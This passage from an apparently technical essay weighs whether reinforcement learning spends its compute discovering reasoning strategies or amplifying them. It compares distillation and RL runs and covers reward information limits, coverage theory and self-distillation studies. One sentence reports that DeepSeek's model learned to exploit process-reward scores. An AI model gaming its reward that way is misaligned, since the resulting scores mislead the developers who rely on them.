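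Wilhelm and Kao caution that the lower figure does not mean that training with a process reward model needs less learning. The reward model's own compute enlarges the total, which shrinks the share that updates take. Their accounting rules alone come close to producing both numbers. They charge a LoRA update 85% of the cost of a full update, plus a little for the added matrices. With the usual factors of 2 and 6, any run that trains once on each rollout then has an update share of about 5.1/(2 + 5.1), or 0.72. When a reward model with 7 billion weights also reads every rollout from a model with 3 billion, the share becomes

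$$\frac{5.1 \times 3}{2 \times (3 + 7) + 5.1 \times 3} \approx 0.43$$

Because every problem got two rollouts, the update share may have had very little room to vary among runs with the same kind of reward. If so, nearly all of the rule-based runs, good and bad, had a share of about 0.72, and that figure is little evidence of which division works best. One of their own checks is consistent with this reading. In the runs that compared model sizes, a constant that ignored the update share predicted the reward with a lower average error than any of the curves fitted to that share.

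The experiments were also small. The largest budget is labelled 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, less than 5% of a single step in the running example. With two rollouts per group and a right-or-wrong reward, a group gives a signal only if exactly one rollout is correct, which happens at most half the time. On two mathematics benchmarks, the best setting for each kind of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4%, a spread smaller than the sampling error for 500 test problems. Wilhelm and Kao acknowledge that they used a single model family, repeated few runs and ignored hardware effects, and they do not claim that any one share is best in general. Their advice to report the three parts separately still applies to other runs.

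### Why sampling time is not discovery time

These figures cannot confirm or refute the claim that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to find strategies. A rollout takes the same compute to generate whether it comes before or after the first success, and GRPO keeps sampling while it amplifies strategies it has already found.

In the earlier example with two strategies, about 99.9% of the sampling came after the first success at a learning rate of 1, but only about half did at a learning rate of 1,024. If sampling took 80% of every step, the hardware timings would show 80% in both cases.

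Some of the sampling in the runs above clearly had little to do with discovery. In the GLM-5 test, the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, so more than half of the groups showed only that it could already solve those problems. In the arithmetic stage of CantoneseLLM v2, the reward levelled off after about a third of the 150 steps, but the model kept generating 128 rollouts per step until the end.

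Before the long stage of the same project, Cheng and colleagues tested the larger model on 13,225 problems, with four attempts at each coding problem and eight at each of the others. They excluded from training the 28.0% it never solved and the 18.4% it always solved. The model had therefore solved every training problem at least once before the stage began, yet generation still took 87% of the step time. That time cannot have been spent reaching a first correct answer on these problems. Training may still have involved some discovery, because some of the earlier successes may have been guesses or have used a poor method, and training also rewarded reasoning in Cantonese, which the initial test did not score.

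*SRT* (2026) reports that a model's rollouts for the same question are often very similar from one pass over the training data to the next, and *Beat the long tail* (2025) finds that they most resemble those from the most recent passes, in both wording and structure. Both papers use this similarity to speed up generation. They use earlier rollouts to guess the next several tokens, and the model checks those tokens together instead of generating them one at a time. The similarity suggests that much of the sampling repeats reasoning the model has already produced, but it is weak evidence about discovery, because a single new approach among thousands of near-copies would hardly change the average similarity.

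Faster generation can also lower the share of time spent on sampling without changing what the model learns. *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025) describes a method that speeds up sampling while leaving the probabilities of the generated text unchanged. If such a method doubled sampling speed in a run that spent 80% of its time sampling, that share would fall to 67%, but the model would find and amplify its strategies in the same number of steps.

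Sampling can take most of the hardware time even in on-policy distillation, where the teacher already has the strategy, because the student still generates every rollout one token at a time. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same rollout system for on-policy distillation as for reinforcement learning. If distillation reaches a given accuracy with much less compute than RLVR, it must do so mainly by using fewer or shorter rollouts, since each token takes the student as much compute to generate in either method.

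## The argument from cheap distillation

Hardware timings cannot separate discovery from amplification, so the main argument that discovery takes a lot of compute is that distillation takes much less compute than reinforcement learning.

### The comparisons in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3

DeepSeek made an early comparison of this kind in January 2025, using Alibaba's open base model Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with GRPO on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 updates, and fine-tuned another on 800,000 texts generated with R1, its much larger reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a pass@1 of 47.0% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning and 72.6% for the distilled copy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high school mathematics contest. The distilled copy also led by 17 points on a coding benchmark and by smaller margins on two others. DeepSeek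 concluded that small models need enormous computing power for large-scale reinforcement learning and may still do worse than distilled ones.

The training settings suggest that the reinforcement learning run took roughly three to four times as many FLOPs as the distillation run, if the texts had the same average length. Reinforcement learning used about 5.1 million rollouts (10,000 updates of 512 each), at $8N$ FLOPs per token for sampling plus training. Distillation went through the 800,000 texts two or three times, at $6N$ FLOPs per token for training alone. This estimate leaves out the training of the teacher, which DeepSeek puts at 147,000 GPU hours. The difference in accuracy is therefore more striking than any saving in compute.

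That difference may partly reflect the choice of baseline. R1's whole recipe alternates fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. According to Interconnects' *RL backlog*, a newsletter article on reasoning models, a fair comparison would train the 32B model with that recipe, and the result would probably beat the distilled model. The article also suggests that large models may keep rare behaviours from pretraining that small models lose, so reinforcement learning has less to build on in a small model. If so, small models would need more compute to discover strategies. In DeepSeek's early failed attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights, the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer and could not use the extra reasoning to improve their accuracy. This suggests that such models also have trouble carrying out a long strategy even when they sample one.

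*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in GPU hours. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already gone through off-policy distillation, and used only mathematics and coding problems.

| Further training | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@64 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.8% | – |
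| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation used a tenth of the GPU hours that reinforcement learning did and scored 6.8 points higher on AIME 2024. It presumably passed reinforcement learning's score of 67.6% well before training ended, so matching that score would have taken less than a tenth of the GPU hours.

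However, the teacher was a different and stronger model. For its smaller models, the Qwen team used either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher, and these score 81.4% and 85.7% on AIME 2024. Unlike the model trained with reinforcement learning, the distilled student could therefore benefit from what a larger model had learned in pretraining and in its own reinforcement learning.

### Distilling a model back into its own base

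In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published an experiment that removes this difference. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, with no prior fine-tuning, by reinforcement learning on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems. They then used on-policy distillation to train the original base model, as the student, with the RL-trained model as its teacher. The teacher and student had the same size and pretraining, and both runs used LoRA matrices of the same rank.

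Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final accuracy on AIME 2024. Distillation matched that accuracy in fewer than 10 steps. The reverse KL also fell to nearly zero, meaning the student and teacher gave almost the same token probabilities on the student's own texts. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning.

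Dividing the second range by the first leaves a factor of roughly 5 to 14, which is how much less compute each distillation step took. The post gives two reasons for this but no separate figure for either:

- **Shorter contexts.** In reinforcement learning, a rollout that runs out of space before giving an answer earns no reward, so the model has to train at about the length it will use in the final test. In distillation, the teacher can score the tokens of an unfinished rollout, so shorter rollouts work reasonably well.
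- **Smaller batches.** A single reward per rollout gives a noisy estimate of how to change the weights, and averaging over many rollouts reduces the noise. Scores for every token carry more information per rollout, so fewer rollouts are enough.

Distillation also requires compute for the teacher's scoring. With a teacher the same size as the student, this raises the compute from about $8N$ to $10N$ FLOPs per token, so a distillation step must have processed about 6 to 18 times fewer tokens than an RL step. For example, a quarter as many rollouts, each half as long, would give a factor of 8.

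Both savings come from having a score for every token, so by Thinking Machines Lab's own explanation, denser feedback accounts for the factor of 5 to 14. Only the reduction from 70 steps to fewer than 10 could be due to skipping discovery, and denser feedback may explain some or all of that too.

The researchers then repeated the distillation with a single training problem, picked at random from the dataset:

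$$\lim_{x \to \infty} \sqrt{x}\left(\sqrt[3]{x+1} - \sqrt[3]{x-1}\right)$$

The student attempted this problem 256 times per step for 20 steps, and the teacher scored all 5,120 attempts. Afterwards, the student's accuracy on AIME 2024 was close to the teacher's. Reinforcement learning on one repeated problem often teaches the model only the final answer (here, 0), although Thinking Machines Lab cites one study with a more positive result. Because the teacher scores the whole of each attempt, the student can keep learning from new attempts at the same problem.

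A limit problem is unlikely to have taught the student much geometry or combinatorics, which AIME also tests. The student more likely learned a general way of working, such as checking its steps, and already had most of the mathematics it needed. This makes the reinforcement learning run look less like a search for many separate techniques. We can't tell from this how long the run took to find that general way of working, or whether the base model already used it sometimes.

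### Kevin Lu's interpretation

Kevin Lu, the post's lead author, interprets the result as evidence that reinforcement learning searches a space of "semantic strategies". In his account, the model tries a small change to an earlier strategy at each step and finds better ones by luck. Most of the compute goes into this search, and little into the weight updates. Distillation needs little compute because the student only has to learn the final strategy, not the intermediate ones from the original run.

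Lu compares this to scientific research, where an answer may take years to find but much less time to explain. He contrasts it with pretraining, where the updates themselves take a vast amount of compute and the result is hard to distil. DeepSeek had described its own training similarly, writing that reinforcement learning lets a model discover reasoning that human examples alone would not provide.

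Lu's argument has three premises:

1. Distillation produces the same behaviour as the reinforcement learning run for a small fraction of the compute.
2. Learning a strategy takes few updates once another model has it.
3. The remaining compute in the reinforcement learning run went into finding the strategy.

If all three hold, discovery took most of the compute.

### How well distillation matches the original run

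The back-distillation experiment is good evidence that distillation reaches the same behaviour. The student matched the teacher in both accuracy and token probabilities, whereas the two methods reached different accuracies in the DeepSeek and Qwen3 comparisons. But the experiment was small, with one model, one reinforcement learning run and a benchmark of 30 problems.

The compute figures exclude the teacher's training. If the reinforcement learning run takes 1 unit of compute, distilling the result back into the base model adds 0.01 to 0.02 units, so a developer who wants a single copy saves no compute. If ten students shared one teacher, each would account for 0.11 to 0.12 units. Leaving out the teacher would therefore be misleading in a claim about the total compute needed to produce a model, but it is reasonable in Lu's argument, because he is trying to explain the compute used in the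 teacher's training.

Distillation can also save compute by reusing work already done in the teacher's run. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the student continue from points in the many rollouts that the teacher produced during reinforcement learning, instead of starting every attempt from the beginning. On mathematics and search tasks that involve tools, this was at least four times faster per rollout than ordinary on-policy distillation, with similar or better accuracy.

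*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) includes an experiment similar to the back-distillation test, but with a smaller student. The teacher was Qwen3-8B after 105 steps of GRPO, and the student was Qwen3-1.7B. A variant of on-policy distillation raised the student's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to above 41% within 150 updates. GRPO on the same student reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. Distillation again did better, but it would require much more compute if the total included the teacher's 105 steps, which were run on a model almost five times as large.

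Ordinary on-policy distillation worked less well in the same paper, which shows that a teacher with a good strategy does not guarantee a smooth transfer. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the performance of a student with 0.6 billion weights improved at first, then collapsed partway through training and stayed below its teacher's even after recovering.

By June 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had retired its original models from its training service and moved its public distillation recipes to Qwen3.5-9B-Base, so anyone who repeats the back-distillation test there will use a different model.

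### How quickly a student learns a known strategy

A controlled test in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) supports the idea that a student can learn a known strategy quickly, but the students learned new facts much less well. The experiments used invented tasks and four student models, each trained for three passes over 20,000 prompts. The student's share of exactly correct answers rose from near zero to above 95% in all four models when the teacher had a skill the student lacked, but it did not exceed about 30% when the answers depended on facts the student had never seen. In those cases, the teacher gave high probability to the right digits, while the student spread its probability over several candidates it could not distinguish.

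The speed does not seem to depend mainly on whether the student or the teacher generates the training text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that comparisons of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning usually change several things at once. They independently varied the source of the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, using students from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Forward KL worked well with text from either model, while reverse KL did better on the student's own text. On this evidence, DeepSeek's off-policy comparison and Thinking Machines Lab's on-policy one can both be used to examine the same question.

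Even so, we can infer little about how many updates the original run needed from how few the student needs. Lu's "intermediate strategies" could be different strategies that the model used and then replaced, or the same strategy at successive stages, used in 1% of rollouts, then 10%, then 90%. Distillation skips them either way, and in the earlier example with two strategies, at a learning rate of 1, nearly everything it skipped was amplification. Thinking Machines Lab reported no strategy labels for the teacher's rollouts, so its results leave both possibilities open.

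### Two differences between distillation and reinforcement learning

The third premise, that the remaining compute went into discovery, has the weakest support, because the teacher in distillation both has the strategy and scores every token. Separating the two effects would take four kinds of run:

| | One reward per rollout | A score for every token |
|---|---|---|
| **No teacher has the strategy** | RLVR: 70 steps | Reinforcement learning with scores for intermediate steps: not measured |
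| **A teacher has the strategy** | Reinforcement learning with the teacher's scores added up into one reward per rollout: not measured | On-policy distillation: fewer than 10 steps |

Thinking Machines Lab measured only the top-left and bottom-right cells, which isn't enough to separate the effect of knowing the strategy from the effect of dense feedback. If the true reduction in steps was ninefold, either one could account for all of it, or each could have cut the number of steps by a factor of three.

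The post gives both explanations. Thinking Machines Lab introduces the experiment to measure the efficiency gained from denser reward, and argues that a reward gives a fixed amount of information per rollout, regardless of length. It concludes that dense rewards could improve learning efficiency by an order of magnitude. Lu offers the search explanation only later, in a separate section. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) also attributes the efficiency of on-policy distillation to dense credit assignment, combined with training on the student's own text.

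The top-right cell is hard to fill because it is hard to build a judge that can score each step without having the strategy. DeepSeek tried process reward models, the nearest available tool. It found that general reasoning has no clear unit for a step, that automatic checks of a step's correctness were often poor, and that the model learned to exploit the scores. DeepSeek concluded that the benefits were small compared with the extra compute, but it judged the method as a whole and did not estimate how many steps dense feedback would save.

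The Qwen3 comparison offers some indirect evidence about the bottom-left cell. Before reinforcement learning, the 8B model had already trained on its teachers' texts, so it had seen the kind of reasoning they used. At that point, it solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so few of these successes can be lucky guesses. After 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, the model's pass@1 had risen by 12.6 points, but it still solved 27 problems within 64 attempts.

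The run therefore mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. On-policy distillation from the same starting point still took a tenth of the GPU hours, which suggests that dense feedback from a stronger teacher can save a lot of compute even when there is little left to discover. The evidence is only suggestive, because the reinforcement learning run may have found better strategies for problems the model already solved occasionally, which pass@64 would not show. Distillation's gain at pass@64 is also tiny, from 90.0% to 93.3%, or one more problem.

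Thinking Machines Lab's remarks about batch size also suggest that its reinforcement learning run had little to discover. The lab says small batches are enough when the student can already produce the teacher's behaviour, and it attributes the savings from back-distillation to this. By the lab's account, then, the base model could already produce the kind of reasoning that its reinforcement-trained version used. In another experiment, where the student was further from its teacher, the lab needed about 2,000 rollouts per step for 150 steps, compared with a default of 256 per step.

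The length of the run supports this. Seventy steps of 1,024 rollouts, as in the running example, would give about 72,000 rollouts, so a strategy that appears once in a million would probably never turn up. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, which gives rare strategies many more chances to appear, so the back-distillation result may not apply to runs of that length.

Dense feedback can also reduce the compute needed to discover a strategy. Suppose a strategy needs three unusual moves in a row, and the student makes each one 1% of the time. The student will complete all three in about one rollout in a million, and until it does, RLVR has no success to reinforce. In on-policy distillation, the student makes the first move two or three times in a batch of 256, and the teacher's scores immediately make that move more likely, whatever happens in the rest of the rollout. Once the first move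 is common, the second appears more often, and then the third. A student can therefore learn a strategy in a few steps even if the base model almost never completes it, as long as each move is common enough for the teacher to score.

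## How much a reward can teach

If on-policy distillation saves compute mainly because it scores every token, it should save compute even when there are no strategies left to discover. Information theory limits how much a model can learn from a single reward, and experiments from 2026 test whether denser feedback saves compute without a stronger teacher.

### At most one bit per rollout

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) explains that in policy gradient methods such as GRPO, each rollout provides a roughly constant number of bits of information, however long it is. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the information available grows with the number of tokens.

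The proof starts from the update that one rollout produces. This is the product of $S$, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the rollout more probable, and the advantage $A$. The model wrote the rollout before any reward came back, so $S$ adds nothing to what the training history already revealed about the reward function $R$. Only the advantage can add something, and therefore

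$$I(S \cdot A;\ R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

where $I$ is the information the update carries about the reward function and $H$ is the entropy of the advantage, the average number of bits needed to record it. An advantage with $B$ possible values has an entropy of at most $\log_2 B$. A pass-or-fail reward has two values, so it carries at most one bit. GRPO's advantages also depend on the other rewards in the group, but 16 such rewards still hold at most 16 bits between them.

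A reward carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of $p$ it carries

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. GRPO also needs at least one success and one failure in a group, which happens with probability $1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$ in groups of 16.

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per step of 1,024 rollouts | Groups of 16 with a GRPO signal |
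|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,024 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.469 | 480 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 83 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 12 | 1.6% |

The figures are symmetric around 50%, so the model learns as little from a problem it solves 99% of the time as from one it solves 1% of the time. The success rate on each problem matters, rather than the average across problems. A model that always solves half its training problems and never solves the rest averages 50% but learns nothing from the rewards.

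When successes are rare, the scarce information shown at the bottom of the table and slow discovery are the same problem. The first success takes $1/p$ rollouts on average, so the rewards up to that point carry about $H(p)/p$ bits in total, which is close to $\log_2(1/p) + 1.4$ when $p$ is small. That is 11 bits for a success rate of one in a thousand and 21 bits for one in a million. The second case requires less than twice as much information but a thousand times as many rollouts.

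### How little a reinforcement learning run may need to store

If reinforcement learning absorbs so little information, a small number of trainable weights should be able to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this by training the open model Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which can supply at most 320,000 bits. Training the smallest LoRA adapter, with about 3 million weights, gave the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion of the model's weights. With Qwen3-8B-Base on the harder DeepMath problems, adapters of different sizes and full fine-tuning again progressed almost identically, and both produced backtracking and self-checking.

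The rewards for R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Ordinary text carries about one bit per token for a language model, so the rewards carried no more information than 5.3 million tokens of text, which is fewer than the running example generates in one step. GPT-4's pretraining data was about $10^{13}$ tokens, nearly two million times that 5.3 million, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

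The adapter results fit both explanations of where the compute goes, because a small change to the weights could hold a newly discovered strategy or make an existing one more common. They do suggest that reinforcement learning adds little compared with what the base model already contains.

### Why few bits can be enough

Thinking Machines cautions that the limit is an upper bound, and that a model that never earns reward learns nothing. It adds that the bound may apply only to policy gradient methods, because an algorithm that trains the model to predict its environment could learn more from each attempt. In the blog post *sft v rl* (2025), which collects researchers' reactions to the argument, Susan Zhang similarly attributes the limit to giving a single binary reward at the end of a rollout. With rewards for intermediate steps, the information can grow with the length of the rollout.

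Learning can be fast even if the limit is low. Picking one of a million methods the model already has takes about 20 bits, and one training step at a 50% success rate can supply up to 1,024 bits. Learning a language from scratch would take far more, so a small amount of information from rewards can be enough for a strong base model but not for an untrained one. All of the information in a reward is also about whether the answer was right, whereas much of the information in a text is about wording that doesn't affect the result.

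Counting tokens can therefore overstate how much a method teaches. Suppose the developer fine-tunes a model on its own rollouts that passed the check. Training then has a target at every token, but the model wrote those tokens itself. The only new information is which of the 1,024 rollouts passed, which is at most 1,024 bits, the same as in RLVR.

Bits also do not convert into compute at a fixed rate. Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning when rollouts are thousands of tokens long. Yet the back-distillation experiment used only 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning.

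How quickly a model learns also depends on how the algorithm uses the information in its rewards. In the earlier two-strategy example, the first success identifies A as the better choice, and by then the rewards have supplied about 11 bits. Exact policy gradient still took about 1,013 steps at a learning rate of 1 because each update was small. *sft v rl* reports a related remark by Rishabh Agarwal that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a one-in-ten solution.

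Real strategies succeed only some of the time, so learning from scarce feedback does take compute. Suppose that checking the algebra raises a model's success rate from 50% to 60%. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), detecting the difference takes about 385 rollouts with the check and 385 without it. If the check raises success by only one percentage point, it takes about 39,000 of each, or 77 steps in total at 1,024 rollouts per step. These numbers only indicate the scale, because GRPO doesn't run this test and the same rollouts can provide evidence about thousands of habits at once. Still, a run could spend dozens of steps on credit assignment even if every useful habit was common from the beginning. The compute for credit assignment grows with the inverse square of the strategy's benefit, while the compute for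 discovery grows with the inverse of its frequency.

### Coverage and the limits of better exploration

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study the compute needed for discovery by counting two things separately: how many answers an algorithm samples and how many it submits for a reward. Their learner tries to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model, so a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer to where it started. The main quantity is the coverage coefficient,

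$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the best policy for that objective. A large coefficient means that the base model gives some of the best policy's answers very little probability.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If the base model's success rate on a problem is $p$, that factor works out as

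$$C_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{p + (1-p)e^{-1/\beta}}$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 957. As $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches $1/p = 1{,}000$, the average number of samples needed to get the first success.

The main theorem is a lower bound. Leaving out constants and assuming the model has enough adjustable features, any algorithm in this setting must draw at least about

$$\min\big(C_{\text{cov}},\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big)$$

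samples in the worst case, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in reward. The only escape is to request rewards for a substantial fraction of all possible answers, which is out of the question for long texts.

In the proof, one good answer is hidden among many. The algorithm must either keep sampling from the base model until the answer turns up or search through settings of the weights until one makes the answer likely. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of features. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any model in the permitted family, so updating the model along the way does not avoid the bound in the worst case.

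Foster and colleagues assume a narrow family of "linear softmax" policies, which resemble a language model with every layer frozen except the last. They also assume that the family contains the best policy and that the algorithm learns about the model's features only by sampling. The hard case uses a single problem, so it leaves out how success on easy problems can help with hard ones.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, explores more efficiently by drawing many pairs of answers from the base model and requesting rewards only for pairs that differ in ways it has not yet examined. The number of rewards it needs then no longer depends on coverage, although the number of samples still grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. This would help greatly where each reward requires an expert's judgement or a long computation. In RLVR for mathematics, sampling takes most of the time and checking answers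 takes almost none, so the algorithm would save little time.

Another of their results suggests a larger saving. Suppose the best policy never more than doubles the probability of any single token, but does so at 30 points in a solution. The coverage coefficient is then 2 for single tokens but $2^{30}$, or about a billion, for the complete solution. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm that explores from partial answers can find a good policy with a number of samples that depends on the token-level coefficient. The algorithm requires the value of a partial answer to follow a simple linear pattern, so that the results from some partial answers predict the results from others. They regard it as a proof of concept, and its dependence on other quantities is much worse than SpannerSampling's. Standard GRPO does not explore from partial answers, because it always restarts from the problem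 statement.

Coverage theory supports the discovery explanation only where the starting success rate is very low. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, the coverage coefficient is at most 4, so the theory gives no reason to expect a long search. Foster and colleagues cite earlier work that found good coverage in existing models on tasks of interest.

### Dense feedback without a stronger teacher

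Self-distillation can test credit assignment more directly, because its teacher scores every token without having had its own reinforcement learning run. The teacher is the same model given extra information.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model attempts each problem several times. For each failed attempt, SDPO builds a new prompt containing the question, a correct attempt at the same problem if there is one, and any error message from the environment. The model then rescores the failed attempt after this prompt, and each token's advantage is the change in its log-probability, as in on-policy distillation. Only the rescoring adds compute, since the model generates no new text.

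When the environment returns only right or wrong, SDPO cannot correct a failed attempt until some attempt in the group has succeeded. Like GRPO, it therefore needs a first success on each problem, and any saving on that problem comes after that. On chemistry questions with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, SDPO took 50 minutes to reach the accuracy that GRPO reached in five hours. Part of this sixfold speed-up in training time may be due to SDPO's shorter answers, which take less time to generate and were up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's. Across five subjects and two models, SDPO's final accuracy averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better on biology with both models.

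On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, SDPO also had access to error messages and failed tests. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generations and ended at 48.8%, compared with GRPO's 41.2%. To test whether the benefit came from the content of the feedback or its density, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's token advantages into a single number per rollout, which keeps the content but removes the density. This version beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both content and density contributed.

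Another of their comparisons suggests that content mattered more for final accuracy on these problems. When the teacher's prompt included only the model's own correct solutions, the student reached 42.6% after 60 steps, little more than GRPO's 41.2% after 80. Adding the error messages raised the student's accuracy to 48.3%. GRPO does not use those messages, so a good part of SDPO's advantage in coding came from information that a pass-or-fail reward leaves out.

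Error messages can also speed up discovery. Hübotter and colleagues selected problems that the base model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, or fewer than about one success per 2,000 attempts. Updating the model after each failure took a third as many attempts to find solutions as repeated sampling did. RLVR would not have helped here, because a pass-or-fail reward gives no direction before the first success.

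### Whether the savings hold up

The coding result has a serious weakness. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that SDPO was trained and tested on the same problems, with only some test cases held back. They split the problems into separate training and test sets and ran both methods for 200 steps with four random seeds.

| Change in accuracy on unseen coding problems | GRPO | SDPO |
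|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

SDPO learned the training problems faster at first, which reproduces the original finding. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on both Qwen3 models, but not on Olmo. The fourfold saving therefore applies to learning particular problems and is poor evidence about the compute needed to learn a general strategy.

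The chemistry result held up better in the reproduction, where Qwen3-8B reached 77.7% with SDPO and 68.9% with GRPO. But SDPO lowered the model's accuracy in the four other subjects by an average of 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 1.6.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a different form of self-distillation, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher's prompt contains a reference solution from the dataset. With Qwen3-1.7B, OPSD scored higher than GRPO on every mathematics benchmark after the same number of steps. OPSD's rollouts stopped at 1,024 tokens and GRPO's at about 16,000, so OPSD potentially generated one-sixteenth as much text. GRPO had stalled, and within 100 steps more than half of its batches had no variation in reward and so produced no update.

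Adhinarta and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the difference between Qwen3's two modes rather than to dense feedback. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long "thinking" phase. In their reproduction, the student wrote with thinking turned off and the teacher scored with it turned on. Removing the reference solution barely changed the teacher's scores, so the student was mostly learning to behave as the same model already did with thinking on. They note that Shrestha and Tessier reached the same conclusion at about the same time. On this account, OPSD mainly shows that a behaviour can be transferred with little compute from a model that already has it.

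Self-distillation can lower the accuracy of models that already think at length. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (ICML 2026) covers five Qwen3 and OLMo models on three sets of competition problems. Self-distillation with a solution in the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 60% to about 50%. The loss occurred mostly when the models were allowed long answers. Under short length limits, self-distillation could improve accuracy by making the reasoning more compact.

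Ordinary on-policy distillation from a larger teacher improved the same kind of student, but adding the solution to that teacher's prompt reversed the gain. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* links the damage to places where several continuations are still plausible. A teacher that has the solution doesn't need to reconsider, so it gives little probability to words that begin a reconsideration. Training then makes the student check and backtrack less often, even though it lacks the solution and still needs to reconsider.

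Adhinarta and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why the quality of the scores matters so much. They consider a single problem with a right-or-wrong reward and take as the teacher the best KL-penalized policy, the same $\pi^*_\beta$ as in coverage theory. On-policy distillation from this teacher, fine-tuning on its texts and policy gradient then all move the weights in the same average direction. Dense scores from such a teacher can reduce the noise and change the size of the update, but its average direction is still the one that the rewards alone would eventually give. Actual self-teachers fall well short of this ideal. On Qwen3 models, the updates from SDPO and OPSD agreed less than GRPO's with the direction that would raise reward on unseen problems, and often pointed away from it.

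### How much of the gap is credit assignment

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the 5- to 14-fold saving in compute per step in back-distillation to denser feedback. That is about half of the total saving on a logarithmic scale, so skipping discovery can explain at most the remaining factor of 7 to 10.

Discovery probably explains less than that. For it to account for 60 of the 70 steps, at 1,024 rollouts per step, a single strategy would have to appear only about once in 61,000 rollouts, or the run would have to find a series of less rare strategies one after another. Neither is impossible, but small improvements to common habits could take just as long to pick out from noisy rewards. Credit assignment and gradual amplification most likely took the bulk of this run's compute, and discovery a minor share. This is a judgement, because the rollouts have no strategy labels to check it against.

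The number of scores alone cannot explain the saving. The self-distillation methods SDPO and OPSD also score every token, but their teachers' preferences often fail to help on new problems. The teacher in back-distillation had learned over 70 steps which choices help a model that does not have the answer. Back-distillation reuses what that teacher learned, so it avoids repeating the original run's credit assignment as well as its discovery of strategies.

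The main difficulty changes as problems get harder. At a 50% success rate, almost every group of 16 attempts gives a signal, and the difficulty is working out why some attempts succeeded. At 0.1%, more than 98% of groups give no signal because every reward is zero, so better credit assignment cannot help. Richer feedback, such as error messages, can still help, as can a strategy supplied from outside.

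## When transferring a strategy is expensive or fails

A strategy supplied from outside saves compute only if the student can learn it quickly, which is the second premise of Kevin Lu's argument. The student in the back-distillation experiment learned quickly, but others have needed far more training, and some have ended up worse than they started.

### Two ways to gain ten points

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on reasoning texts written by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. After 400,000 prompts, the student scored 60% on AIME 2024. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, its accuracy had risen in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, by 4.3 points per doubling. If that trend continued, the student would reach 70% at about 2 million prompts and 80% at about 10 million.

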